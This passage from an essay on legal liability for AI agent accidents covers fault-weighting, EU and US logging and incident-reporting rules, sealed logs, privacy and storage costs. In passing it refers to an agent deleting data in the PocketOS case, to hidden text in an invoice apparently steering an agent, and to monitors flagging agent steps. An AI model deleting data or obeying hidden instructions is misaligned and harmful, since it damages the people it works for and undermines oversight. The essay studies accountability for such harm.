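| Wholesaler | 0.1 | 0.7 | 22% | 58% |
| Product company | 0.6 | 0.2 | 52% | 28% |
| Model provider | 0.3 | 0.1 | 26% | 14% |

On the same evidence, the wholesaler's share is (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.22 with the first set of weights and (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.58 with the second.

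If the loss was $100,000 and a court reduced the wholesaler's claim by the wholesaler's share of fault, the wholesaler would recover $78,000 with the first set of weights. With the second set it would recover $42,000, or nothing in a state that bars claims by victims who are at least half at fault. The wholesaler becomes at least half at fault when the weight for standards falls to one third.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people will disagree about the weights, but say the tensor makes the disagreement visible. They want the parties to record the weights before using the system. Visible weights are an advantage over a jury's percentages, which combine facts and values in one number. Recording them in advance could work well between companies that agree on the weights in a contract. But a supplier with more bargaining power could insist on weights that favour it, and an injured outsider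 would not have agreed to any of them.

The numbers in the table are also less objective than they look. In the paper's example, a monitor tracks an agent browsing the web and flags a badly chosen search as a sign of likely failure. The paper attributes that search to the developer of one of the agent's skills, for not specifying what the skill should look up. But the model might have ignored even a clear specification. The monitor estimates which steps tend to come before failure, and an investigator would need further tests to show who caused those steps.

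The tensor is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a calculator, because the investigator has to consider each party separately and record the evidence for each number. A court should be suspicious of an expert who reports only the final percentages.

### What the law requires companies to keep and report

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a family sued after seven months, the logs could already be gone. For most of these systems, the Act does not specify that the logs must include the full input or the system prompt.

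These duties have not started yet. The EU has moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Even then, an ordinary accounts assistant or coding agent would probably not count as high-risk.

The Act also requires companies to pass information along the supply chain. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to tell product companies about their models' capabilities and limitations, although providers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. When the high-risk rules start, component suppliers will generally have to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. Reed and colleagues describe companies keeping knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons,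 and these requirements should help with that. But they mainly concern how a system works in general, and would not necessarily give the product company the model provider's log of a particular accident.

The rules on reporting incidents differ in who has to report and how soon.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | With the high-risk rules |
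| EU, most advanced general-purpose models | Model provider | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025; the Commission could enforce it from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, including a death or injury from loss of control of a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
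| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The two state laws focus on the largest dangers and the companies that train the models. Neither would have required a report about the PocketOS deletion, which injured nobody. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, so an injured person could not get one through a public-records request.

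The EU AI Act requires a deployer that discovers a serious incident in a high-risk system to tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes that deployers inform the provider and the authorities at the same time, and that they get access to the provider's testing records. Simultaneous reports would be better for the evidence, because the provider may be at fault. Under the Act, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes until it has told the authorities. That rule should stop a provider from quietly replacing a faulty model, but the provider could still be the first to interpret the logs.

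### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Keeping every conversation for years would put people's privacy at risk. A toy's log contains what a child said in their bedroom, and an office assistant's log may contain medical letters or salaries. A thief or a curious employee could read these logs, and most of them would never help an investigation.

A company could keep full records only when an agent does something with outside effects, such as paying an invoice or deleting a file. This would have worked for PocketOS, but not for a toy or a companion chatbot, where the conversation itself may cause the harm. For those products, the company could keep encrypted conversations for a limited period, and longer if someone reports an injury.

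Sealed logs can reduce both the privacy risk and the risk of tampering. The product company encrypts each entry and immediately sends a short digital fingerprint of it to an independent organisation. If the company later changes the entry, the fingerprint no longer matches. The organisation doesn't see the contents, and the company could give it part of the decryption key so that neither can open the log alone.

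A seal cannot show that the entry was true or complete when the company made it. If the software never recorded the hidden text in the invoice, even a perfect seal would only preserve an incomplete entry. But if the company later deleted the entry, the fingerprint would remain as evidence that something was missing, and a court could take that into account.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse disclosure. A system prompt may be valuable to competitors, but an investigator can read it without publishing it, and courts can already protect secrets when they order disclosure. The companies have a better argument when the log would reveal how to bypass a model's safeguards, but even then an investigator could publish the finding without the method.

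Hu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that detailed records favour large companies and slow down useful products. They reply that lack of trust is the main obstacle to using agents, so better records would help companies sell agents. That may be true of the industry, but it does not help a small product company pay for record-keeping this year.

Storing the logs should be affordable. If the log of each agent run takes up 0.8 megabytes and a company handles 10,000 runs a day, six months of logs come to about 1,440 gigabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, they would cost about $29 a month to store. Securing the logs, removing personal details from them and answering requests for them would cost far more, which is another reason to concentrate logging on actions that can do serious damage.

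An independent investigator could address several of these objections. With powers like those of the NTSB, it could collect the logs from every company involved, test the original model under confidentiality and publish the facts without the private conversations. Within days of an accident, it could also order companies to preserve their records, before the injured person knew which companies to sue. Neither the EU nor the United States has such a body for AI accidents in general. For now, an injured person's best option is usually to write quickly to all the companies that may be involved and ask them to stop deleting their records.
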